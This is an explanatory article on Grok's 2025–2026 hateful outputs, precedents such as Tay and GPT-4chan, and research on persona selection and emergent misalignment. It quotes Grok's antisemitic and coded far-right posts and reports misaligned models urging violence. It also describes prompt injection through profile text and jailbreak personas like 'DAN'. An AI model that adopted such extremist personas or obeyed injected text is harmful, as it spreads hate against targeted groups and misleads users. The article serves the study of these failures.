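xAI deleted the block and published a new prompt. The words "politically incorrect" were soon back, with a stricter condition. The Decoder quotes the new line, which told Grok not to shy away from such claims if they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Another new line allowed Grok to ignore a user who demanded a partisan answer to a political question. The joke proved hard to remove, and Willison quotes xAI's admission that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

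### The ironic extremist register in Grok's posts

Many of the posts were hateful in a recognisably ironic extremist style. The clearest sign is "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game villain, which Grok later defended as "pure satire". The Daily Stormer's style guide had already given its writers the same defence. But Grok also gave straightforward descriptions of what Hitler would do, which are difficult to read as satire.

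The remark about the surname is coded. Regular readers of far-right forums would recognize "every damn time" as a meme that antisemites post under Jewish names, while other people might read it as a complaint about left-wing activists. The words "as they say" suggest that Grok's reply was drawing on a familiar saying. Grok also used the word "pattern" in several posts. On far-right forums, people who talk about "noticing patterns" usually mean that they blame Jews for something. Burke also quotes Grok coyly calling Hitler "history's mustache man".

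Grok also adopted a mock-heroic tone, presenting itself as a brave truth-teller whom the authorities were about to silence. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, quotes a deleted post: "if Musk mindwipes me tonight, at least I'll die based." The Decoder quotes another in which Grok thanked Musk's "recent tweaks" for having "dialed down the woke filters". It also reproduces an antisemitic conspiracy theory that Grok wrote in rhyme and ended by asking whether this was a conspiracy or just facts. Grok replied to critics that "truth ain't always comfy".

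There is no reliable estimate of how often Grok wrote this way on 8 July, because people saved and shared the replies that shocked or amused them most, and xAI deleted many others. Screenshots can also mislead, because users can hide instructions to Grok in a post that looks harmless. There is little doubt that Grok wrote the main posts, since several news organisations quoted them independently during the episode and xAI apologised for them. But some may have needed more prompting than the screenshots show.

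### Tay

Microsoft had a similar embarrassment nine years earlier. In March 2016 it launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter (now X). Microsoft had given Tay a playful, apolitical character without anything like a modern system prompt. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes the character as a young, good-natured American woman whose replies were meant to amuse. According to Tay's website, the developers used cleaned and filtered public data, along with material by writers who included improvisational comedians.

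Users supplied most of the offensive material. Some found that they could make Tay post anything they liked by telling it to repeat a phrase. But eWeek notes that Tay soon moved from parroting users to producing racist and political remarks of its own. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would change through conversation, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the website's promise that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Outsiders could not tell how much of an offensive reply came from what Tay had picked up from earlier users and how much came from the message it was answering.

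Tay soon denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. BBC's *Tay* reports that Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". He also accepted some responsibility because Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

Tay and Grok had little in common technically, although Tay is often cited as Grok's predecessor and hostile users got both chatbots to praise Hitler on the same social network. Tay predated the design that today's language models are based on, and Microsoft had not instructed it to be offensive.

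### GPT-4chan

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher deliberately made a chatbot that spoke like /pol/. He started with GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI had pretrained but not turned into an assistant, so it had not been trained to be polite. Kilcher fine-tuned it on the archive of /pol/ posts that Papasavva and colleagues had built. He did not need to give it instructions about tone or politics because it had learned to continue text from the board. Its bots replied to whatever was in the threads.

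According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, the bots made about 15,000 posts on /pol/ in a day, and users took several days to realise they were dealing with a machine. By Kilcher's count, the bots made more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) found the bots' posts as vile as the ones they were based on. The bots used racial slurs and contributed to antisemitic threads.

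Kilcher called the model "good — in a terrible sense" because it captured the board's "mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust" of information (Mellor, 2022). His description covers both a style and an outlook, and the model had learned both. Nearly all the fine-tuning data combined /pol/'s style with its content, so the experiment could not show whether a model can learn one without the other.

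Kilcher had not told the board's users that some posters were bots, and he published the model on Hugging Face, which later took it down. Percy Liang and Rob Reich, a computer scientist and a political scientist at Stanford, led a public condemnation that researchers from many companies and universities supported.

### Grok and "white genocide"

In mid-May 2025, two months before "MechaHitler", Grok began bringing up the claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. Czopek describes a user who wanted to check a pitcher's reported pay and got an answer that did not mention baseball.

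On 15 May xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, which it said had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not publish the added text, but researchers reconstructed something close to it. According to State of Digital Publishing, they began their prompts with an instruction to always treat the "white genocide" claims as true and cite the anti-apartheid chant "Kill the Boer". The model then showed the same odd behaviour, even when asked how many times HBO had changed its name. An instruction of that kind is therefore enough to produce such replies, though the wording of the original is still unknown.

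Users had asked only ordinary questions, and nobody has linked the episode to new training. Grok's tone was cautious rather than irreverent, though it kept returning to one subject. It described a claim as "highly debated" and then reported that South African courts had called it "imagined". In the same month, Grok also produced Holocaust denial in a similarly sober style, writing that it was "skeptical" that six million Jews had died because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives".

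It was also the second time that year xAI had blamed an individual for an instruction. In February, users had found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer said an employee had added it. After the May episode, xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review. Journalists could therefore read the "politically incorrect" line in July, although publication did not reveal the old instructions that the faulty update restored.

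### Characters written to be extreme

In August 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several characters that users could talk to, and TechCrunch confirmed it. The characters included a homework helper, a therapist and an "unhinged comedian", whose instructions to come up with insane ideas were written in capital letters with a lot of swearing. The prompt for the "crazy conspiracist" included the line "You spend a lot of time on 4chan, watching infowars videos". Infowars is the conspiracy-theory outlet founded by Alex Jones. The prompt also told the character to suspect everything and say "extremely crazy things" while sincerely believing it was right.

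The wording came from the website, which makes it better evidence than a chatbot's recital of its own instructions, which the chatbot can make up. xAI had described the character's reading habits and let the model infer the views and the voice, rather than asking for a tone and leaving the model to supply a character. A user then chose to talk to that character. The instruction to be sincere is the opposite of the deniable joking on /pol/, even though 4chan is in the character's list of sources. The reports were about the prompts and were not a response to a public outburst like the one in July.

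Gab wrote political views into its chatbots' prompts. In January 2024 it launched nearly 100 chatbots, including versions of Hitler and the terrorist Ted Kaczynski. Wired reported the following month that several of them questioned whether the Holocaust had happened. Its reporters also obtained the instructions for Arya, Gab's default chatbot, by asking for them. They included the line "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and directions to believe that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 American election had been rigged.

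Arya's opinions are easy to explain because its instructions stated them. It is less clear how Gab trained Arya and how much that training contributed. As with the "white genocide" posts, an ordinary question was enough to elicit these opinions. Arya is a useful contrast with Grok in July, when no known instruction mentioned Jews or Hitler.

### The incidents of 2026

In early March 2026, users on X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments that held nothing back. Sky News' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* found replies that attacked Islam and Hinduism with profanity and racist abuse, and others that mocked football disasters. Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium, in which 97 of them died, and insulted the city of Liverpool. An account with Celtic branding asked Grok to be vulgar about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow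 rivals, and not to hold back. Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at their own ground, Ibrox.

Gulf News' *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X* describes a user who wanted Grok to "really try to offend" Manchester United supporters. Grok responded with a post about the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, including eight of the club's players. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, and that the posts also concerned the death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota.

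The abuse of religions was bigoted, but the football posts belong to a different tradition from /pol/. British football crowds have long sung about their rivals' dead. This is known as tragedy chanting, and prosecutors now bring cases over it. Hillsborough is a familiar and notorious theme in vulgar banter about Liverpool, so asking for that banter invites references to it. The users named a target and demanded offence, but they did not mention a disaster in the requests that the reports quote.

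When other users objected, Grok defended its post as an "exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter" and wrote that football supporters are not a protected group under British hate speech law. Grok did not respond to some requests for vulgar comments, which Sky News took as a possible sign that xAI had blocked certain wording. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". On 9 March an X executive, Wifredo Fernández, told a parliamentary committee that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*). xAI had blamed a change to the prompt for both 2025 episodes, but X did not do so this time, and the reports do not include the instructions that Grok was following.

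In August 2026, users wrote inflammatory statements into their X profiles and got Grok to repeat them. Grok posted a false accusation that its owner, Elon Musk, had viewed child sexual abuse material, and a call for his assassination. Grok's output then attributed the posts to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means placing text where a model will process it, to affect what the model does. Grok's explanation is not evidence in itself, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of its own faults, but it fits what the users had done.

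These shocking posts show little sign of a persona, because Grok was copying words the users had written. An ordinary program that reads profiles aloud would have produced the same sentences. The case most resembles the early hours of Tay, when users dictated phrases for it to repeat.

### The incidents compared

The table separates each developer's instructions to its chatbot from the chatbot's training and users' input. For Grok, "undisclosed" means xAI has not published enough about its training for outsiders to assess what part the training played.

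| Incident | Instructions | Training | What users supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Playful young woman, by design; no request to offend | Filtered public data and comedians' material; changed through conversation | Coordinated abuse and phrases to repeat |
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | None about tone or politics | GPT-J, fine-tuned on 134.5 million /pol/ posts | Live threads on /pol/ |
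| Gab's chatbots, early 2024 | Extremist beliefs and characters, stated outright | Unclear | Ordinary questions |
| Grok, "white genocide", May 2025 | Unauthorised direction on one political topic | Undisclosed; no change reported | Mostly unrelated questions |
| Grok, "MechaHitler", July 2025 | Published: substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. Restored by accident: be "based", be willing to offend, reflect the post's tone | Undisclosed in detail; includes posts from X | Troll bait, leading questions and extremist threads; some replies unprompted |
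| Grok's characters, August 2025 | A conspiracy theorist who frequents 4chan; an "unhinged" comedian | Undisclosed | A choice of character; no public outburst reported |
| Grok, "vulgar" posts, March 2026 | Not reported | Undisclosed | Requests to be vulgar about a named target |
| Grok, profile text, August 2026 | Not reported | Undisclosed | The offending sentences themselves |

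## The view that the instruction selects a learned character

None of Grok's known instructions in July 2025 called for it to name itself "MechaHitler" or blame Jews for anything. One explanation for why it did both is that its underlying model had already learned characters who talk this way, and an instruction to be "based" and willing to offend made one of them the most likely speaker. On this view, the model treats an instruction about manner as evidence of who is talking and fills in that character's other traits.

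*Alignment fine tuning is character writing* describes a harmless case. In a 300-word character sketch, a novelist mentioned that the character was half French. When the novelist told a language model to answer as this character, the model brought up wine and cheese in its first reply, although nobody had mentioned food.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues named this view the persona selection model in February 2026, but credited the idea to earlier writers. They hold that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then draws out and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

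The model has a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, some more probable than others, so "selection" is a slightly misleading word. For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question. Training gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the answer and less to the others. Several remain possible when training ends, so the text of a conversation, including the system prompt, can still change how probable each one is.

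The theory accounts for some results that are otherwise hard to explain. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States had 38 states. That was true in the 1880s, when a person who used those names might have been alive. In another, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". The opening words implied an AI with a secret goal, and the model supplied one familiar from writing about AI takeover, where an AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock figure. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded that goal.

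*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence that post-training does not erase the other characters a model has learned. If it did, an instruction would have nothing to select. Directions for character traits, extracted from a model early in pretraining, still steered the finished assistant. Post-training had weakened some traits but had not rebuilt them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that an assistant can also pick up traits from characters who have no direct connection with it. Assistants fine-tuned only on third-person stories about humans absorbed traits from the characters they resembled.

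### Goedecke's argument about Grok

The blogger Sean Goedecke applied much the same idea to Grok in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard...*, before the idea had this name. He argues that chatbot personalities are "discovered, not made". Pretraining gives a model a vast "personality space", post-training narrows it to a region, and the system prompt narrows it further to a recognisable Grok or Claude. Developers can push a model towards a trait they want but have little control over which other traits lie close to it. He concludes that it is hard to make a chatbot only slightly right-wing, because the push may carry it "all the way to Mecha-Hitler".

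He does not think the problem is limited to the right. Google had pushed its image generator towards showing diverse people, and in February 2024 it routinely drew black Nazis, which Google had not wanted either.

Closeness in this space comes from what people have written, which may not match how the world is. Goedecke points out that in the 1980s "dungeons and dragons" would have been close to "satanic ritual sacrifice" because of the moral panic about the game. So even if irreverence and Nazism are close together inside a language model, it does not follow that irreverent people tend to be Nazis.

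Unlike xAI, Goedecke bet that the main cause of the July episode was post-training with human ratings, since Nazism seemed "too extreme to be achievable with the system prompt". He also guessed that the prompt contained some phrase about sounding like Mecha-Hitler. The block that xAI later published has no such phrase, and the company said that the underlying model had not changed. If xAI is right, Goedecke was wrong about the main cause, but his broader argument is stronger, because a few sentences of instruction did what he thought would take training. If xAI's account is incomplete, he may have been right about the training as well.

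In a later post, Goedecke wrote that a little nudge to Grok's views on South African politics could make it call itself "Mecha-Hitler". This conflates the incidents of May and July 2025, which xAI said had separate causes. The instructions restored in July did not concern South Africa, so the July episode is poor evidence that a nudge on one political topic spreads to others, though it is better evidence about the effects of a nudge in tone.

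### An instruction as evidence

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the idea precise:

P(persona | text) ∝ P(text | persona) × P(persona)

The left-hand side is the probability that a particular character is speaking, given the text so far. P(persona) is the prior, the probability of that character before considering the text. P(text | persona) is the likelihood, the probability of finding this text where that character is about to speak. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, we multiply prior by likelihood for each character and divide each product by the sum of all the products.

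Training text often describes people just before it quotes them, as magazine profiles and forum biographies do. It therefore makes sense to ask how likely an instruction is, given a persona, even though the developer writes the instruction. An introduction that calls someone "not afraid to offend" might precede a comedian's jokes or a forum poster's rants, but would rarely precede the words of a bank's help desk.

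Suppose a model could be speaking as any of four characters: a helpful assistant, a comedian, a contrarian scholar or an extremist forum poster. Its developer tells it to be "based" and offend people, and it is then given a thread where users are baiting it. The priors and likelihoods in the table are invented, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Persona | Prior | Likelihood of the instruction | Likelihood of the thread | After the instruction | After the thread alone | After both |
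|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 24% | 88% | 7% |
| Comedian | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 32% | 6% | 10% |
| Contrarian scholar | 0.035 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 18% | 1% | 2% |
| Extremist forum poster | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 26% | 5% | 81% |

For the forum poster, multiplying the starting probability of 0.005 by the instruction's likelihood of 0.2 gives 0.001. The products for the assistant, comedian and scholar are 0.0009, 0.0012 and 0.0007, so the total is 0.0038. The instruction therefore raises the poster's probability from 0.5% to about 26%, although the comedian is still more likely. Multiplying by the likelihoods of the thread as well raises it to about 81%. Without the instruction, the same thread leaves the poster at about 5%, because the assistant starts with a much higher probability.

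Together, the instruction and the thread make the poster much more likely than the assistant, even if neither mentions Hitler. The odds of the poster against the assistant start at 1 to 180. The instruction multiplies them by 200 and the thread by 10, which brings them to about 11 to 1.

Multiplying the likelihoods in this way assumes that the instruction and the thread are independent once we know who is speaking. If we know the speaker is a comedian, for example, knowing that the instruction is present doesn't help us predict the sort of thread. This assumption was probably false for Grok, because the restored block included an instruction to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. A hateful thread may therefore have had more influence with the block than without it.

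The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.2. If the instruction were no more likely to introduce a forum poster than a comedian, the likelihood would be 0.02, and the poster would reach only about 3% after the instruction and 30% after both. Making the poster ten times rarer initially would have almost the same effect, because only the product of prior and likelihood matters. The formula therefore shows only how strong the association would have to be for a request for irreverence to bring in extremist politics.

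### Testing the formula on real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this formula on personas in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conversations in which an assistant was asked whether it would say various statements and answered yes or no as a psychopath, a narcissist or another unusual character would. They varied the number of these examples up to 128 and measured how often the model's next answer matched the character.

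Because evidence multiplies the odds, it adds to their logarithm. Bigelow and colleagues used this equation:

log odds of the persona = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α) + *am*

Here *b* is the model's initial leaning, *N* is the number of examples, and *m* is the strength of any steering towards the persona. The constants γ and *a* set how much the examples and the steering count, while α makes each further example count for less. When the log odds rise steadily, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving at first, then climbing steeply, then levelling off.

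The equation's predictions for data that the researchers had held back correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, averaged over five personas. It also predicted how many examples would tip the model into the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. Near the tipping point, a small addition to the text can change behaviour abruptly. If Grok worked in a similar way, a modest change to its prompt could have had a dramatic effect in threads that had been just short of that point.

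However, Bigelow and colleagues worked with small models and a simple choice between adopting a persona and not adopting one. Their equation describes averages over many questions. Their prompts also contained examples of a character's answers, whereas xAI's instructions described a manner, and the examples of extremist talk came from users.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that an ideal predictor provably carries out Bayesian inference when its training text comes from certain simple statistical sources, but that no theorem extends this to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. The Bayesian formula may therefore predict what a chatbot does without describing the computation that produces it.

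A model's own words are also part of the text it continues. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) took replies that a model had written in character and measured how improbable each successive word was under a different system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". The opening words were very improbable, but over the next several dozen tokens (words or word fragments) the text became nearly as predictable as it was with the right character prompt. The paper offers a Bayesian interpretation, which it describes as speculative, in which probability shifts away from the Assistant as evidence for the character accumulates. Under that interpretation, a far-right catchphrase at the start of a Grok reply would have made similar language more likely in the rest of the reply.

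### The original emergent misalignment result

The best evidence that a narrow intervention can bring out a whole character comes from fine-tuning. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it wrote such code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as expected. More surprisingly, it was also misaligned on unrelated subjects. When a user complained about her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman.

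Betley and colleagues then tested whether insecure code was harmful in itself. They trained another model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for security holes, for instance for teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so they concluded that the assistant's apparent intent mattered more than the content of its answers. Persona selection explains the difference, because someone who writes flawed code for a lesson is probably a teacher, while someone who slips the same flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless.

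Even training on lists of numbers could have this effect. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Sequences generated without the instruction had almost no effect. Format therefore matters as well as character, which the simplest version of persona selection does not explain.

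Betley and colleagues also found misalignment when they trained a model on insecure code straight after pretraining. The model had no assistant training for the code to undo, so lost restraint is a poor explanation of this result, although it may still contribute to misalignment in finished chatbots.

### The features behind it

These experiments recorded only what models wrote, but Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the characters inside GPT-4o. They first produced additional misaligned models by fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment. When a user wanted money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

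The researchers then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They had trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activity as it processed ordinary pretraining text, so the features represented things GPT-4o had learned before it was trained as an assistant. They gave both models 44 questions likely to bring out misalignment and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of these, examined the 40 most harmful more closely, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

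The strongest was a feature they called the "toxic persona". When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the model began to answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in the feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

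In web text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The study prints three passages. In the first, two German airmen of the Second World War laugh about firing at mansions. The second is a mock-patriotic history of Texas that jokes about slavery, and the third reports on a prize for sexist remarks, won by students who had joked about rape. All three include joking about cruelty, so the feature is closer to the Daily Stormer's style than the word "toxic" suggests. But three passages are too few to show that the joking activates it.

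Wang and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning would strengthen such a feature. They added the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved for all the sets of bad advice and worsened for almost all the sets of good advice. Training rewards better prediction, so strengthening a villainous persona already in the model is an easy way to learn bad advice, and the persona's other opinions become stronger too. The formula describes a similar process, with a prompt instead of training examples.

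The villain became active in the misaligned models, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that other features became less active. Turning some of them back up restored good behaviour. Turning many of them down in the original model did little to make it misaligned, so a weaker assistant is apparently not enough to produce a villain. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred benign examples could also restore the model, which suggests that the helpful persona had lost influence but was still there.

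### Sarcasm among the ten features

Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. The researchers labelled them "sarcastic advice", "sarcasm/satire", "sarcasm in fiction" and "what not to do", and two more loosely related features "understatement" and "scathing review". In real chatbot conversations, the first three were most active when users told the assistant to be sarcastic. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* also found sarcasm features becoming more active in four open models, where steering individual features could worsen or reduce misalignment.

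This part of the study is the most relevant to irreverent chatbots, because a developer who asks for sarcasm is asking for an ordinary comic manner. In GPT-4o, the researchers could produce harmful answers by turning up features associated with that manner, with no bad advice in the prompt and no fine-tuning. So a sarcastic voice can lead to bad conduct, as well as the reverse.

Satire may explain part of the connection. One passage that strongly activated "sarcastic advice" was a mock guide to creating a hostile workplace, which tells executives to dismiss demands for equality as "political correctness", though its author meant the opposite. A model that learns to continue such writing still has to produce the bad advice, and a user who sees that advice without the rest of the article has no reason to read it as satire.

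The steering result has two weaknesses as evidence about tone. The researchers chose these features out of 1,000 because they caused misalignment, so other sarcasm features may well be harmless. Their grader also had instructions to count a harmful answer as evil even if the model seemed to be joking. That rule is sensible for a public chatbot, but it means some of the measured misalignment may have been dark humour.

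Different features also caused different kinds of harm. Adding the toxic persona made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while "sarcasm/satire" could cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. "Misaligned" therefore covers several characters, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour.

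### The "edgy persona"

Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each, and they gave high scores to wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a set of written examples, so the models had little to copy. The models still became misaligned, which the researchers took as a sign that training was drawing on something the models had already learned.

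The original o3-mini had often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. Some of the models rewarded for bad advice named other characters, and did so on many more questions than the original. These characters included "AntiGPT", a "bad boy" persona, an "edgy persona" and "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), which users had invented to get chatbots to ignore their rules.

Though nobody had asked these models to be edgy, they had learned to give bad answers and sometimes described the character who would give them as edgy. The similarity to Grok is at least a striking coincidence. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its answer, and this training led from bad answers to an edgy character, whereas xAI's prompt started with the character.

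### From fine-tuning to instructions

Work by Wang and colleagues partly connects the effects of fine-tuning to those of instructions. They collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts, which users write to get round a chatbot's restrictions, and had another model pick out those that assigned the chatbot a transgressive character. The toxic persona feature's peak activity was higher on one of these prompts than on an ordinary request in about 96% of pairs, and higher than on a jailbreak that used another method in 93%. So text alone can activate the feature that fine-tuning made more active, at least when the text describes a transgressive character in detail.

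Marks and colleagues cite broader evidence from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in models' activity for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. System prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning could all move a model along the same directions. The "evil" direction broke down into smaller features, including insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. These features resemble Grok's behaviour on 8 July, although Chen and colleagues were not studying Grok.

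*Many Are My Names* (2026) examined personas assigned by prompt. Compared with the default assistant, these personas had additional features for narrative, tone and concepts, and features deeper in the network increasingly reflected the speaker's traits and subject matter. A prompted persona therefore includes both a way of speaking and subject matter. However, the prompts named a role, so this does not show that asking only for a way of speaking would also bring in the subject matter.

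The main weakness in applying the OpenAI study to Grok is that none of the study's experiments used a short instruction to be irreverent. Its training sets contained bad advice and code, and its jailbreaks described characters at length. The study also found toxic and sarcastic characters, but not a specifically far-right one. The political satire it prints for the sarcastic-advice feature mocks Donald Trump and Republicans who ignore climate change. Nobody outside xAI has made comparable measurements on Grok.

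### How complete the persona selection model is

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how today's assistants behave, but "overall unsure" whether they explain all of it. The possibilities they describe range from a model that is like a neutral operating system, running the Assistant with no aims of its own, to one that is an alien creature only pretending to be the Assistant. AI researchers jokingly depict the alien creature as a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a mask.

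An intermediate possibility is that a chatbot trained to keep users engaged learns a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. Each persona would be a learned character, but the drive for engagement would not belong to any of them. This possibility is especially relevant to Grok because the restored block included an instruction to keep replies engaging. xAI has not said whether it also trained Grok for engagement, so outsiders cannot tell whether Grok has such a mechanism.

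In some experiments, the Assistant's traits appear even when the model is writing as someone else. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user reported a coin toss. Heads meant that Claude would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant that it would have to plan a mass poisoning. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Before post-training, the model treated the coin as roughly fair over many versions of the test.

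If the Assistant were simply a character with its own lines, its preferences should not affect the user's coin. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for the same bias at successive stages of training in OLMo 3, an open model. The bias appeared in the ordinary chat version when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but it appeared at no stage in a parallel version built for step-by-step reasoning. Post-training can therefore spread a character's preferences beyond its own part of the dialogue, but does not always do so. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but acknowledge that the alien-creature view could also explain the result.

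Some of the results this theory was meant to explain also fit it poorly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a questionnaire about moral values to compare models playing eight toxic characters with models trained on insecure code. None of the eight characters matched the answers of the insecure-code models. Other characters might match, but the result is evidence against the idea that training on insecure code simply selects a villain learned earlier.

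Marks and colleagues also doubt whether the theory will last. A model learns its characters in pretraining, so longer and more intensive post-training could produce behaviour that resembles none of them. Developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide to how assistants behave.

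## The view that the posts or the company's training did it

According to the persona selection explanation, Grok's behaviour came from characters the model had learned in pretraining. xAI instead said that a software fault made Grok echo the people it was answering. Several outside experts thought it more likely that xAI had changed how it trained the model, and some of them linked the change to Elon Musk's wishes.

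### xAI's explanation

xAI's argument is that the underlying model stayed the same and that the restored instructions changed its behaviour. Of the three lines that the company blamed in its statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, it was most specific about the instruction to reflect a post's tone and context. It said this line led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Musk's complaint that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" makes much the same point.

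xAI also said that it normally tests the account's instructions against the range of personas found on X. The restored block presumably escaped that test, because nobody had meant to release it.

Some outside evidence fits this explanation. In *No Grok No*, written during the episode, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that by all reports only Grok's public account had gone wrong, not the Grok that people used in a private tab. If both ran on the same model, the difference must have come from the instructions, the surrounding software or the posts. But xAI didn't name the model version behind the public account in its statement, so outsiders can't be sure the two ran on the same model.

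After deleting the block, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the replies, to confirm the problem was gone. These simulations and xAI's earlier tests of individual lines are the only known attempts to reproduce the behaviour. xAI did not say how many threads it used or how often each version of the instructions produced a hateful reply. The three lines may have caused nearly all of the hateful replies or made an existing fault more frequent.

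### How a thread affects a reply

When a user tags Grok, xAI's software combines the company's instructions, the posts in the thread and sometimes search results into one text, which the model continues. Markers separate the company's words from the users', and post-training teaches a model to give the company's words more weight, but users' words still affect what it writes. A hostile thread can supply phrases to repeat, claims that the model treats as information, and cues about what sort of person is likely to post next.

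McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) gave an early demonstration in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. They asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is fighting a secret satanic elite. GPT-3's answers were neutral at first. When asked whether the anonymous "QAnon" was really a military intelligence official, it replied that there was no evidence of this. The researchers then asked the same questions again, but first gave GPT-3 three example questions with answers written as a believer would write them. GPT-3 now said that QAnon was a military intelligence official. It also denied that QAnon was antisemitic, although it had earlier said that QAnon had posted antisemitic comments. It even advised against vaccines, a subject the examples didn't cover, because they "are used to sterilize people".

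GPT-3 could also continue threads from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that existed from 2011 to 2017. It wrote replies from several users with different viewpoints and invented new threads on topics that suited the forum. A short passage in the prompt was enough to get convincing propaganda from GPT-3, whereas the researchers had needed 10 to 12 hours of fine-tuning on extremist manifestos to get it from the older GPT-2. But OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-3 to behave as an assistant, so the study shows what a model does with extremist text when it has little training to resist it.

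Today's assistants have had that training, and text in the prompt can still change their behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless questions and answers about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, without naming him. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. After about ten, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions had fallen from about 92 to about 53, on a scale of 0 to 100 graded by another model. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also began to identify as Hitler but stayed much better aligned, scoring between 70 and 80 even after 32 facts, when Llama scored between 20 and 30.

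Other material had no such effect. Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples of archaic bird names in a prompt and saw essentially no change, although fine-tuning on those names had changed a model's behaviour. Betley and colleagues also failed to produce emergent misalignment with examples in a prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt has to point to a character the model already knows well.

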